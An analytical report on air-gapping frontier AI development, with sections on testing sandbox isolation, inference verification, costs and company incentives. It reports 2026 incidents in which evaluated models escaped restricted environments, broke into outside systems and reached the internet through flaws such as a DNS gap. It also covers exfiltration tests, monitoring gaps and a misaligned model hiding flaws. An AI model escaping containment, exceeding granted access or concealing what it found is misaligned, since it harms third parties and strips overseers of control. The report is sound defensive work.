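The passage announcing the delay, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), does not mention isolated networks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, while smaller-scale internal research continues. Amodei said the delay could last longer if progress is unsatisfactory. Six weeks is too short to build a Red Zone, so any security gains by January will probably come from software and staffing, perhaps including some of the controls Anthropic identified while building its prototypes.

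## Testing whether the isolation holds

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was evaluating got out of a restricted environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI described the environment as "highly isolated" in its first statement. The company had "tested and validated" the sandbox beforehand, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but the models found previously unknown flaws.

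The environment had no air gap, so the incident is weak evidence about whether air gaps work. It is better evidence about testing, because a company checked its isolation and still missed a way out. Anyone judging an isolated environment needs to know what each test can miss. The table below lists the tests in the order a company should run them, since testers need the map to know where to look for exits. The last two columns are judgements.

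| Test | What a pass shows | What a pass cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Map every connection | No known route leads outside, even through other systems | That nobody has installed hidden equipment |
| Attempt forbidden egress | The routes that testers tried are closed | That an unknown flaw would not open one |
| Try to remove dummy weights | The cap on outgoing data works, and staff notice a large theft | That keys and algorithmic insights are safe |
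| Check attestation records | Known machines reported approved software | That the approved software is safe |
| Test physical entry | Doors and guards stopped these testers | That staff would refuse a bribe |
| Repeat after each change | The earlier results still hold | That the change added no new kind of flaw |

### Mapping the connections

Staff start by listing everything that has a cable, a radio or a slot for a removable drive. They compare purchase records with the equipment they find on site, and firewall rules with actual traffic. For each connection, they record what the machine at the other end can reach. OpenAI concluded in its technical report on the July incident that blocking direct internet access was not enough, because shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links could provide indirect routes.

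Testers should assume that an attacker can take over any machine on the map. For example, a file server might connect to both the isolated cluster and the vendor's update service. Its configuration blocks traffic between the two, but an attacker who controls the server can use it to connect the cluster to the internet. Software can mark each machine as compromised in turn and search for a path outside. With 200 supporting machines, a computer can easily run the 200 searches for single machines and the 19,900 for pairs.

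The map of an SL5 Network should show far fewer routes, but probably not zero. The encrypted links between sites may run over cables the company does not control. An attacker who took over both encryptors at one end of a link could have a way out.

Records will not reveal hidden equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which proposes a way for outsiders to check a cluster's traffic, does not cover undeclared computers. Finding those requires a physical search.

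### Trying to get out

Next, testers install small programs on every kind of machine inside the environment. These programs continually try to contact a server that the company owns outside it. Some should run on shared services and with administrator rights, because an attacker would try to get both. Testers should also watch the outside server, since a message can get out even if no reply comes back. Occasionally, they should open a route on purpose, in a spare part of the network with nothing sensitive on it, to check that the test programs work, because a broken program would also fail to make contact.

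Even a basic version of this test would probably have caught a mistake that affected Anthropic. In July 2026, the company reported three incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during cybersecurity tests. Irregular, an AI security company, supplied the test environment. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left the environment connected to the internet, according to a correction in Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

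InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs, only six of which were involved. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. An automatic attempt to reach the internet before each run would have been an easier and more reliable check. Anthropic has since added technical verification that its sandboxes are isolated, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. OpenAI also said it would review the isolation it expects from outside testers.

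Unknown flaws are harder to test for, because no list of known attacks includes them. Testers can instead give themselves control of a shared service and see how far they can go from there. They don't have to find the flaw an attacker would use to take over the service, because the test assumes that one exists. That assumption seems reasonable after July.

### Stealing dummy weights

In the third test, testers put a file of random numbers in a Weight Enclave and try to get it out. The file should be the size of a compressed copy of the model, since a thief would probably compress the weights. Testers should never use real weights, because getting them out would be a real leak.

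To check the hardware cap, testers should first take full control of every computer in the enclave and send the file out as fast as they can. One day is long enough. At a cap of 0.15 megabits per second, no more than 1.6 gigabytes should get out in 24 hours. If 3 gigabytes get out, either the cap is faulty or there is another exit. Testers also need to add up the caps on all the exits, because a thief could use three links capped at 1 megabit per second each to send 3 megabits per second.

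The second attempt tests the monitoring, so it should be slow and disguised as normal traffic, and only a few people in the company should know about it. Suppose testers send out 0.1 megabits per second, or about 1.1 gigabytes a day, and staff take 30 days to notice. By then the testers have 32 gigabytes, about a quarter of a 125-gigabyte compressed model. Executives learn more from that fraction than from a statement that the company monitors its traffic.

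These two attempts test only the enclave's boundary. Testers should also try to carry the dummy file out of the building on a drive, and to extract a dummy key from the hardware that protects it. Even then, they will not have tested several of the routes Nevo lists, such as side channels and compromised suppliers.

A company can also leave a fake weight file in place permanently. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open it, so any attempt should set off an alarm. OpenAI is adding deception-based tripwires to its research environment, although it hasn't described them.

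### Checking records and doors

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires continuous attestation checks with tamper-evident logs. In one common design, each log entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it, so an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next one. An auditor who keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint elsewhere can tell whether anyone has rewritten the log since.

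The auditor should compare the log with the company's purchase records and the machines on the floor. Any machine on the floor but not in the log needs an explanation.

Valid log records are only as reliable as the company's list of trusted software. In its work on confidential inference, Anthropic notes that the keyserver, which releases decryption keys, ultimately decides whether to trust an environment. If an attacker can add a program to the keyserver's list, the log will show that program as approved, so the auditor also needs to check who can change the list.

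Physical testers try to follow employees through the doors, use borrowed badges, bring in a phone, plug in a device, and leave with a drive. They also set off alarms and time how long the guards take to arrive. If an intruder sets off the alarm on reaching a wall and needs four minutes to cut through it, guards who take five minutes to arrive would leave the intruder alone inside for a minute.

A handful of failed break-in attempts is weak evidence that the isolation holds. If each attempt had a one-in-five chance of success, ten attempts would still all fail about 11% of the time. Testers also can't realistically stage an armed attack, and offering employees fake bribes would raise legal and ethical problems.

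### Repeating the tests and acting on the results

OpenAI warns in its technical report that networks change quickly, and that several unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap. Repairs need testing too. In early July, OpenAI found that its models had compromised an internal service. It rebuilt the service, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. The next day, models reached the internet again by exploiting a different flaw.

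Thiergart and colleagues require exfiltration tests but don't say how often, so a company could test once every few years and still comply. It would be better to run the automatic egress attempts continuously and the other tests when something changes. The company should make a new map after adding a service or cable, check the attestation records after a firmware update, and run a physical test after building work. It could repeat the full dummy-weights test every quarter and whenever it changes the equipment at the enclave's boundary.

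Tests should also measure how people respond, because OpenAI had several early warnings. An internal team saw unauthorised internet access in late May, more than six weeks before the models broke into Hugging Face's systems. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Staff traced it to an evaluation, but the on-call responders advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

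The monitoring tool raised an alarm in June, but people did not respond to it properly. A test that ends when the alarm goes off would not have revealed this failure. Testers should keep timing until someone stops the suspicious activity. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity that triggered the alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

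### What OpenAI changed

On July 20, OpenAI blocked all outbound connections from its research sandboxes. It then let some work resume under stricter rules, which delayed parts of its frontier research. The technical report and OpenAI's August account of its new safeguards describe the longer-term redesign.

OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code to be sandboxed in virtual machines that limit access to the host computer. It also requires stronger isolation for software that an attacker could compromise through the model outputs it processes. A malicious output could exploit a flaw even in a program that only reads the model's answers.

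Two separate layers of network controls now surround these workloads, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster's infrastructure, so code that breaks out of the sandbox is still restricted by the second layer. High-risk workloads are not allowed to reach the internet directly or through another system, although some can use a service that stores copies of web content. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries.

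OpenAI has removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active even when nobody needs them. An attacker can use a service that thousands of jobs can reach to move between those jobs. Separate services cost more to run, but a break-in then affects fewer jobs.

The most useful change may be OpenAI's rule that compromising one workload or supporting service must not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. Testers can check this by taking control of each service in turn. But the rule is only a minimum, because the models in July combined several flaws. An air gap is stricter because software flaws, even in combination, can't create a missing physical connection.

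Finally, OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to attack these boundaries continuously, though in August it described much of this automated testing as still in development. Using models makes sense because the models in July were persistent and found flaws that people had missed. However, the company should also use simple test programs and human testers as a check, because a misaligned model might find a flaw and not report it.

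### Checking that the right model answered

None of the network tests would reveal a saboteur who has replaced a model's weights, because the saboteur doesn't need to send anything out. Anthropic started its inference verification project partly because it was concerned that very sophisticated attackers might modify a model after training, either to sabotage the company's work or to make the model serve their own goals.

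Part of the project is signing token traffic, the stream of text that passes between machines when a model is in use. In general, a machine signs its output by attaching a code that others can check but cannot forge without its key. If someone changes the text on the way, or inserts text from a machine without a valid key, the check fails. But a signature only identifies the machine, so if an attacker replaced the model weights on it, the machine would still produce valid signatures.

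The other part checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* does not explain how the prototype does this, but one known method is to repeat the calculation. A model calculates how likely each possible next token is, and the software uses a random number to choose one. If the server records how it generated the random numbers, a second machine with the correct weights can repeat the steps and should nearly always choose the same tokens. The checker has to allow for a few mismatches because chips round numbers slightly differently. Checking is faster than generating because the checker already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens at once.

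This would detect a substituted model, or a modified one whose answers differ from the original's. But a company may not want to recheck every answer. If it checks a random 1% of them, it has a 95% chance of checking at least one altered answer when an attacker has altered 300, but only about a 5% chance when the attacker has altered five. A backdoor triggered by a rare phrase might affect only a few answers, so the company should check every answer that goes into security-critical code.

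The check cannot detect a backdoor learned during training, because the reference weights contain it. It also cannot detect a malicious prompt, since the correct weights can produce a harmful answer to one.

Inference verification protects integrity but does little to keep the weights secret. A thief who copies the weights doesn't change the model's answers, so every check still passes. With the method above, the checker also needs its own copy of the weights, which gives the company another machine to protect. Verification helps slightly against an attacker who hides pieces of the weights in the model's answers, because this requires choosing tokens the model would not have chosen, and the checker could notice the mismatches.

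Signing has caught one harmless fault, which Anthropic described as "extremely rare". This suggests that the system can detect unusual errors in a very large amount of traffic, but it does not test whether the system would catch someone trying to evade it. Anthropic did not report any faults found by the check on weights. It has also stopped calling the project "provable inference", because its aim is high assurance in the token stream, which it could achieve in several ways.

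### Who should do the testing

A company's own staff can test every day, and they know the system better than anyone else. But they tend to share the assumptions of the people who built it. OpenAI's validation of its own sandbox shows how shared assumptions can mislead even honest testers. A security officer who approves their own company's SL5 facility could make the same mistake.

Other industries already use outside audits. GovRAMP, a programme that vets cloud services for US state and local governments, has third-party assessment organisations carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a system. GovRAMP's *Penetration Testing Requirements Guide* (2020) sets out which attack paths testers must cover and what they must report. A similar guide for isolated AI environments would make it harder for a company to pass by choosing easy tests.

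Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked audit protocols for AI companies seventh in importance among areas of AI security work. They ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming, in which testers imitate a particular attacker, second for cost-effectiveness. However, three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and audits to AI companies and governments, and two of them own part of the company. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and workshop used for the rankings. The paper discloses all this, and RAND had reviewers with no financial interest check whether the authors' financial interests had influenced the recommendations.

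The recommendations still seem sound, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents are good reasons to want better testing. But the market for this work is small, and the same companies can have several roles. Irregular supplied the environment in Anthropic's incidents, and two of its employees appear in the acknowledgments of the SL5 draft. A company should not hire an auditor to check an environment the auditor helped build.

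It also matters who chooses the auditor. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike validate its main findings about the July incident, and the non-profits METR and Redwood Research study the models' behaviour. These reviews were useful, but they came after the failure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), as amended in April 2026, lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic, request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and requires the trust to approve the reviewers. Giving the trust the same power over isolation tests would stop executives from picking a lenient auditor. Anthropic also plans to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments can support evaluators who work inside AI companies, including how to fund them and protect their independence.

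Government red teams are the most realistic testers for SL5 because some agencies carry out the kind of operation that SL5 is meant to stop. But they can imitate only a small part of such an operation. Twenty people working for three months put in five person-years, compared with 2,000 for 1,000 attackers working for two years. The company can partly make up for this difference by giving the red team its network map, its source code and an internal account.

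A government team has conflicts of interest too. An agency might keep a flaw secret to use it against other countries, and a company that wants protection from its own government would be revealing its weaknesses to that government. Government testers can also lose control of a model. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes, so this was not a failure of isolation.

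The company should probably run the automatic tests every day, while an outside auditor checks the results and repeats some of the tests without warning. A government red team, if one is available, should attack the finished site before any covered weights arrive, when the company can still rebuild parts of it without putting a model at risk.

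## Counting the cost and the incentives against paying it

No AI company has published what it would cost to develop its models in isolation. Public figures exist for a few of the costs, but they measure such different things that their sum would be meaningless.

| Cost | Best public figure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Construction premium | Nevo's estimate of tens of billions of dollars for full-scale SL5 facilities | The cost of ordinary sites of the same size |
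| Slower chips | 11–24% longer training steps with confidential computing, measured on one eight-GPU server | Measurements on a large cluster |
| Idle chips | None | How far companies could reschedule work to fill the gaps |
| Extra staff | More than eight full-time employees to keep two people in one Red Zone around the clock | The total for a whole site |
| Slower research | None | The results of Anthropic's tests in prototype environments |
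| Narrower hiring | None | How many current staff would fail the vetting or leave |
| Lost revenue | None | Whether the company would also sell the isolated model |

Nevo's figure covers the whole cost of government-owned sites that companies would help to run. Much of the money would presumably go on accelerators, power and cooling, which a company needs anyway. The premium is only the extra cost of making the site secure. If a site costs $20 billion, $5 billion of that pays for buildings, power and cooling, and SL5 construction adds 30% to the $5 billion, the premium would be $1.5 billion. All three inputs are assumptions, and the 30% is little more than a guess.

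Isolation can leave accelerators idle as well as slow them down. A company with one connected fleet can move accelerators from research to serving customers when demand peaks. Accelerators on an air-gapped network can't serve the public, so the company has to buy enough to meet peak demand on both the isolated and public networks.

In its 2024 safety policy, Anthropic expected its ASL-3 security standard to require roughly 5–10% of employees. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises the company's estimate of the resources needed for containment as vague. ASL-3 does not cover attacks by states that specifically target the company, so SL5 would presumably take more people.

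Lost revenue could be the largest cost or close to zero. A company must either keep a covered model internal or copy its weights to a more exposed service. Keeping it internal is expensive for a company that depends on subscriptions. It is much cheaper for the kind of company Thiergart and colleagues have in mind, which earns more from automated research than from customers.

### What tighter isolation cost OpenAI

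OpenAI's experience in 2026 is the best evidence of how much isolating an environment disrupts the work of researchers already using it. After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research clusters in any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored restricted code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could resume.

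OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. When it announced this on August 18, many jobs involving its upcoming Astra model were still waiting to move to the new environment. Safety and alignment work had priority. The company wrote that its new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not say how much they cost.

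Isolation accounts for only part of the delay. OpenAI also used the time to extend its monitoring and gather evidence that its models were aligned. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's policy had committed it to pausing development if a model posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and that OpenAI had decided Astra posed one.

In the same announcement, OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes extra computing equal to 20% of the inference being monitored. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster, which is too high unless the cluster runs only monitored inference. If monitored inference made up 30% of a company's research computing, the overhead would be 6% of the total. The estimate does not include the cost of isolation,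 which would be additional because a company with an air gap would still need monitoring.

On September 20, an internal OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in DNS filtering, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported. The model used DNS, the system that looks up website addresses, to contact a public chatbot. On September 25, OpenAI announced that it had again paused training, along with evaluation and tool-using inference, for its latest generation of models. ChatGPT and the company's API kept running.

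Training resumed on October 1, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause therefore lasted between six and 11 days, depending on how soon after the escape it began. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their environments, and fixed the flaws the agents found. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* notes that staff have also resumed using the most advanced models internally.

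OpenAI abandoned the run in which the escape happened and planned to start a new one, so it probably lost some of the computing already done. Reuters did not report whether the largest run, on hold since August, had started. Stricter requirements were still slowing releases in November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

These pauses are a poor guide to the running cost of a full air gap. They may overstate it, because rebuilding systems in a hurry while people depend on them costs more than designing them to be isolated from the start. They may also understate it, because OpenAI's new environment is less restrictive than an SL5 Network, where researchers could work only from Red Zones. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

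### A budget for one year

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on research computing, spread evenly over the year. It pays for its accelerators whether or not it uses them, and an hour of lost computing is worth what it cost. Releasing a new model a month late costs the developer $1 billion in profit. These are all assumptions, and the last one varies most between companies.

| What isolation does | Calculation | Cost in the year |
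|---|---|---|
| Cuts throughput by 5% | 5% of $10 billion | $500 million |
| Cuts throughput by 13% | 13% of $10 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Idles a quarter of the computing for a month | One quarter of $833 million | $208 million |
| Idles all of it for a month | One twelfth of $10 billion | $833 million |
| Delays a release by a month | Assumed lost profit | $1 billion |
| Cuts throughput by 5% and delays a release by a month | $500 million + $1 billion | $1.5 billion |

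The 13% is roughly how much confidential computing lengthened each training step in one of the single-server tests. The last row assumes that the delay comes from something other than lost throughput, such as a building that opens late. A 5% loss of throughput already makes a year's work take about 19 days longer, so including that delay again would count some of the harm twice.

Spread over ten years, the $1.5 billion construction premium from the earlier example comes to $150 million a year. On these assumptions, that is less than a third of the cost of a 5% slowdown.

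A company can make up for a 5% loss of throughput by buying about 5.3% more computing, if it can get the chips. A month's delay is much harder to make up for. In a slow industry, the company would still earn most of the $1 billion, a month later. But a frontier model loses much of its value when a rival releases a better one, and the rival's release won't be delayed too, so most of the profit from the lost month is probably gone.

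The company can reduce the cost by isolating less of its research computing. If covered models use only 30% of it, a 13% slowdown on that part costs $390 million instead of $1.3 billion. This is a good reason to keep work on lower-risk models out of the Weight Enclaves.

However, the budget leaves out research delays, which may matter more than any expense it includes. When researchers have to wait two hours for a code review, the accelerators can run other jobs, so the company's throughput looks normal even though its best ideas progress more slowly.

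### Who pays when a model is stolen

A company deciding whether to pay $1.5 billion a year will compare that cost with the losses it expects to avoid. Nevo argues that the company will leave most of the harm out of this comparison. For example, if a foreign state plants backdoors in a model for use in a war, the developer's profits don't suffer in peacetime. If a thief uses stolen weights to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients bear most of the damage.

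Economists call such harm an externality. It is a familiar problem in computer security, where the company that could fix a flaw is often not the one that suffers from it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which models companies' spending on safety, notes that incentives in AI safety can have a similar structure.

Suppose a theft would cost the developer $20 billion and everyone else $180 billion. At $1.5 billion a year, isolation saves the company money only if it cuts the annual chance of theft by more than 7.5 percentage points, while a cut of more than 0.75 points is enough to justify it for society as a whole. If the actual cut is between the two, say three points, isolation is worth buying for society but the company has no financial reason to buy it. These numbers are invented, since nobody has good estimates of the harm or the probabilities, but this gap between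 the company's interest and society's appears whenever outsiders bear a large share of the damage.

The company may also be unable to judge its own risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that private companies may lack the resources or information to develop adequate protection alone. Intelligence agencies may be the only ones who know which states are trying to steal weights, and how. Gekker and colleagues write that threats from states are more than any single company can address, and call for public funding of security that companies can't justify commercially.

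### Falling behind rivals

Nevo also argues that a company that invests heavily in security will lose ground to rivals that don't. Each company therefore waits for the others, even though they might all prefer that everyone use isolated environments.

How much ground a company would lose to an otherwise equal rival depends on how much isolation slows its work, and nobody has published a figure for that. At a 5% slowdown, a year's work would take about 19 extra days, which a good research idea could easily make up. If isolation cut output by a third, a year's work would take 18 months, and few companies would survive that for long. The competitive argument against isolation is therefore weak at the low end of the plausible range and very strong at the high end.

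Automated research makes the problem worse. If a company's models do much of the work of improving the next models, a slower company also gets better research tools later and can fall further behind over time, at the stage when theft would do the most harm.

AI companies reason this way. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them, but it dropped the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It explained this partly by describing what would happen if one developer paused for safety while others continued.

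OpenAI's pauses are evidence on the other side, because the company accepted real delays that no law required. But the pauses were short, and other companies were slowing down too. Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks that summer. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both companies were slowing some work but neither was stopping. The episode shows that companies will accept a delay of a few weeks after a scare, but it is much weaker evidence about whether one would accept a permanent slowdown that its rivals had avoided.

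Companies also have a stronger incentive to stop their models from escaping than to stop spies from stealing the weights. When a model escapes and breaks into other organisations' systems, the victims may find out and the developer's reputation suffers, whereas a state that steals weights keeps quiet. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters. Most of the tightening in 2026 was a response to escapes. Some network controls help with both problems, but shielded walls and vetted custodians do little to prevent an escape that would embarrass the developer.

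### Reasons to pay anyway

The most obvious private reason to invest is the monetary value of the weights. Closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding weights in a GPU's memory, argues that a competitor could serve a stolen model at negligible marginal cost and eliminate the developer's advantage.

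That overstates the commercial damage. The competitor would still need accelerators to run the model, and few large businesses would knowingly buy from a service built on stolen weights. The model would also be out of date within a year. The theft of algorithmic insights could do more lasting harm, since RAND warns that it could save an adversary years of work, but an air gap protects those insights least well.

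Companies have good reason to protect their trade secrets from criminals, rivals and disloyal employees. US trade secret law adds to that incentive, because it protects only owners who take reasonable measures to keep their information secret. A company can meet that test with ordinary good security. Moving up to SL5 costs far more and mainly stops attackers with strategic motives, so much of the benefit goes to the company's government and that government's allies.

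Governments are also customers. Nevo cites a rise of almost 1,200% in the value of AI-related US federal contracts in the year to August 2023, to $4.6 billion. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that model companies are shut out of air-gapped national security work if they can't meet its requirements, and that they can't simply buy the staff, security architecture and relationships needed to do so.

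But this mostly rewards a company for making models that run on the government's isolated machines. OpenAI didn't have to isolate its development to run o3 at Los Alamos. Individual contracts are also small. One that Nevo cites, between OpenAI and the US Defense Department, was worth $200 million, less than half the yearly cost of a 5% slowdown in the budget above. Government business would be a much stronger incentive if agencies bought only from developers that protected their own training sites.

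Liability could in principle make the developer pay for harm to outsiders. If someone uses stolen weights in an attack, the victims could sue the developer for failing to protect them. They would have to show that the developer was careless and that its carelessness led to the harm, even though a thief, possibly a foreign government, deliberately caused it. No theft of weights has been confirmed, so no court has had to decide such a case.

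Courts often judge carelessness partly by what others in the industry do, which helps a developer whose rivals have no air gap either. But following industry practice is not a complete defence. In 1932, a US appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although most owners didn't supply radios. The judge wrote that a whole industry might have lagged in adopting new devices. A court could one day say the same about isolation, but only if experts agreed that it was practical, and Anthropic's doubts in May suggest that they don't yet.

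Liability also can't deter a company from causing harm far beyond what it could pay. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* put OpenAI's value at nearly $300 billion in 2025. A company of that size would lose no more in court over a $3 trillion disaster than over a $300 billion one, since either would bankrupt it.

Together, these incentives probably justify strong commercial security, including limiting outgoing data and isolating the riskiest training jobs. They seem too weak to justify SL5, unless isolation turns out to slow research only slightly. The most likely exception is a company that is far ahead and earns most of its money from internal research, because it would bear more of the loss itself and have less reason to fear its rivals.

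### Obstacles inside the company

Even a company that wants isolation may struggle to adopt it. Gekker and colleagues list cost, integration and organisational capacity among the barriers that can delay or prevent adoption of existing security measures.

A developer can put security ahead of other work when assigning staff, at least for a while. In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team led a company-wide effort that took precedence over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

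If each engineer costs $1 million a year, 150 engineers cost about $38 million for three months. This is tiny compared with the computing bill, though the features they didn't build may have been worth much more. So the money is a smaller obstacle than executives' impatience. An SL5 site takes years to build and protects nothing until it opens, whereas Anthropic's effort lasted a few months and produced results that managers could see along the way, such as clusters that block outgoing traffic by default.

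Isolation also competes with other security work. Anthropic postponed its prototype environment in May because it expected more benefit from broader improvements. That was a reasonable choice, since a company with weak passwords and too many administrators should fix those problems before it builds shielded racks. But there will always be urgent flaws to fix, so a company can use the same reason every quarter to postpone a project whose deadline is years away.

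In 2025, OpenAI kept some projects in compartments called "tents", where only people admitted to a project could see its code and data or discuss it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which summarises a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources, says that the tents made collaboration between teams harder and slowed development. One person said, "you either had everything or nothing". Over time, the company began giving people access to the particular things they needed, so some of these problems may have come from a crude first version.

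City AM adds that the system frustrated some teams, and raises the concern that suspicion of espionage could become xenophobia in an industry with many employees of Asian descent. Both articles draw on the same Financial Times report, so they count as one piece of evidence, and neither reports a measured delay. Still, the complaint is believable because research depends on people noticing that someone else's idea solves their problem.

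The tightening reportedly sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that OpenAI suspected of being distilled from its own. Tents do nothing to prevent distillation. A company that restricts its researchers in response to a threat the restrictions don't address will have more trouble persuading them to accept restrictions later.

SiliconANGLE also reports that OpenAI had air-gapped parts of its infrastructure by mid-2025. The escapes a year later showed that at least some frontier training and evaluation still had routes to the internet. Air-gapping a few sensitive systems is fairly easy, but moving the main research environment behind an air gap is a much bigger job.

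Existing systems are difficult to isolate because they rely on outside connections. A training job may download packages when it starts, check a software licence with the vendor, log in through a cloud service and write its results to cloud storage. Engineers often discover these dependencies only when they cut the connection and the job fails. Nevo notes that leading AI companies can have codebases of up to billions of lines, so nobody can list every dependency by reading the code. This is probably why OpenAI had to review its jobs individually. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes building "an offline world" to replace the live services its models had used.

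Suppose a company has 500 internal services and an engineer needs two weeks to make each one work offline. That is 1,000 weeks of work, or about 20 engineers for a year, and would cost around $20 million at the salary assumed earlier. The cost is modest, but the work may take longer than a year because services depend on one another. For example, the login system has to work offline before anyone can test the storage system. Adding more engineers won't shorten that sequence much, so a company should find the services everything else needs and convert those first, even if it hasn't decided to build an SL5 site.

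## Making isolation the normal way of working

The SL5 Task Force recommends that a company prepare for isolation before it starts working in isolation. The company does the slow work on sites, chips and staff now, while its researchers stay on the connected network. If it later decides that a model needs SL5, it moves that model's development behind the air gap within six months. Nevo recommends a similar strategy to the US government, and argues that having the option does not in itself slow AI progress.

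The main appeal of delaying the switch to isolation is financial. In the example budget above, secure construction cost an extra $1.5 billion once, while a 5% slowdown cost $500 million every year. A company that finished its site but waited three years to switch would avoid $1.5 billion in lost computing, as much as the extra construction cost. At a 13% slowdown, it would avoid $3.9 billion. The site could run ordinary jobs in the meantime.

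However, an attacker may get in during those three years. Malicious firmware that reached a server while it was online would still be there after the switch, so the company would have to wipe and inspect every machine. Keeping the machines meant for Weight Enclaves off the internet from the day they arrive would be simpler. Isolation also can't recover anything stolen earlier, including the algorithmic insights the new model depends on.

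### What has to be ready before the decision

The table lists what a company has to finish before it can promise a six-month switch. The checks in the last column are suggestions.

| Needed in advance | Why six months is too short | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| A hardened site with its own power | Construction takes years | Measure the shielding and time the guards |
| Accelerators that can keep the host out of their memory | Major design changes take about three years | Test a sample |
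| Vetted custodians, guards and code reviewers | Screening and training are slow, especially if the government helps | Count the people who have already worked a shift in a rehearsal |
| Offline versions of internal services | Services depend on one another, so engineers have to convert them in order | Cut the links and see whether a training job finishes |
| Separate machines for customers | The isolated machines can no longer serve the public | Run the customer service for a week without them |
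| A written trigger and a named person who decides | Executives could spend the six months arguing | Read the rule and run a drill |

Vetting alone could make a company miss its deadline. If 200 people need the deepest checks and investigators can finish ten a month, the work takes 20 months. A company that started vetting on the day of its decision would have only 60 people cleared six months later, when it was supposed to be ready.

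Rehearsals are probably the best evidence of readiness. A company could disconnect part of its research cluster for one weekend every quarter and count the jobs that fail. The first rehearsal would probably go badly, but the company would learn which services it had forgotten it relied on.

The trigger is harder to get right. OpenAI determined on August 7, 2026 that its upcoming Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, according to its August account. If switching to SL5 takes six months, OpenAI would have had to decide in early February to have it in place by that date. A company therefore has to base the trigger on a forecast of what a model will be able to do, or stop work on the model during the switch.

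There may also be too little time to prepare. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, while the SL5 Task Force aims to make SL5 an option for companies in 2028 or 2029. If Anthropic's systems reach that point in early 2027, no company will have the option when it first needs it, and developers will have to rely on partial measures or wait. Nevo's proposed pilot facilities could help. They would normally run inference for government clients, but in an emergency they could take in a model whose importance became clear only after training.

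A company might also prepare for isolation but never switch to it. Being prepared gives executives a respectable reason to wait, and they will be most tempted to keep waiting when the trigger for switching is met, because a few months of faster research are worth the most then. A company could reduce this risk by publishing its trigger and requiring the board, or an outside body, to approve any decision to ignore it.

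### An order of adoption

A thief will take the least protected copy of a model. Isolating one stage of development for every model therefore achieves less than it seems to, because the same weights are on a connected cluster during the other stages. It is better to move every copy of one model into the isolated environment before starting on the next. The suggested phases below follow from this reasoning.

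| Phase | What the company does | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prepare | Blocks outgoing traffic by default, caps its rate, lists outside dependencies, orders suitable chips and starts building | Better ordinary security, even if it never switches |
| 2. Isolate inference | Runs one finished internal model on isolated machines and deletes or seals the other copies | Real protection for one model, and practice |
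| 3. Isolate one small project | Takes a modest model through every stage of development inside | A measurement of how much isolation slows research |
| 4. Switch | Moves covered models to the hardened site, with vetted staff | SL5 for those models, if the site passes its tests |
| 5. Start inside | Begins each new frontier model in isolation | No exposed early copies |

Anthropic's plan to run inference in isolated environments fits the second phase. The plan will improve security much more if the company also removes the copies left over from training. Otherwise, it is mainly a test of the isolated environments.

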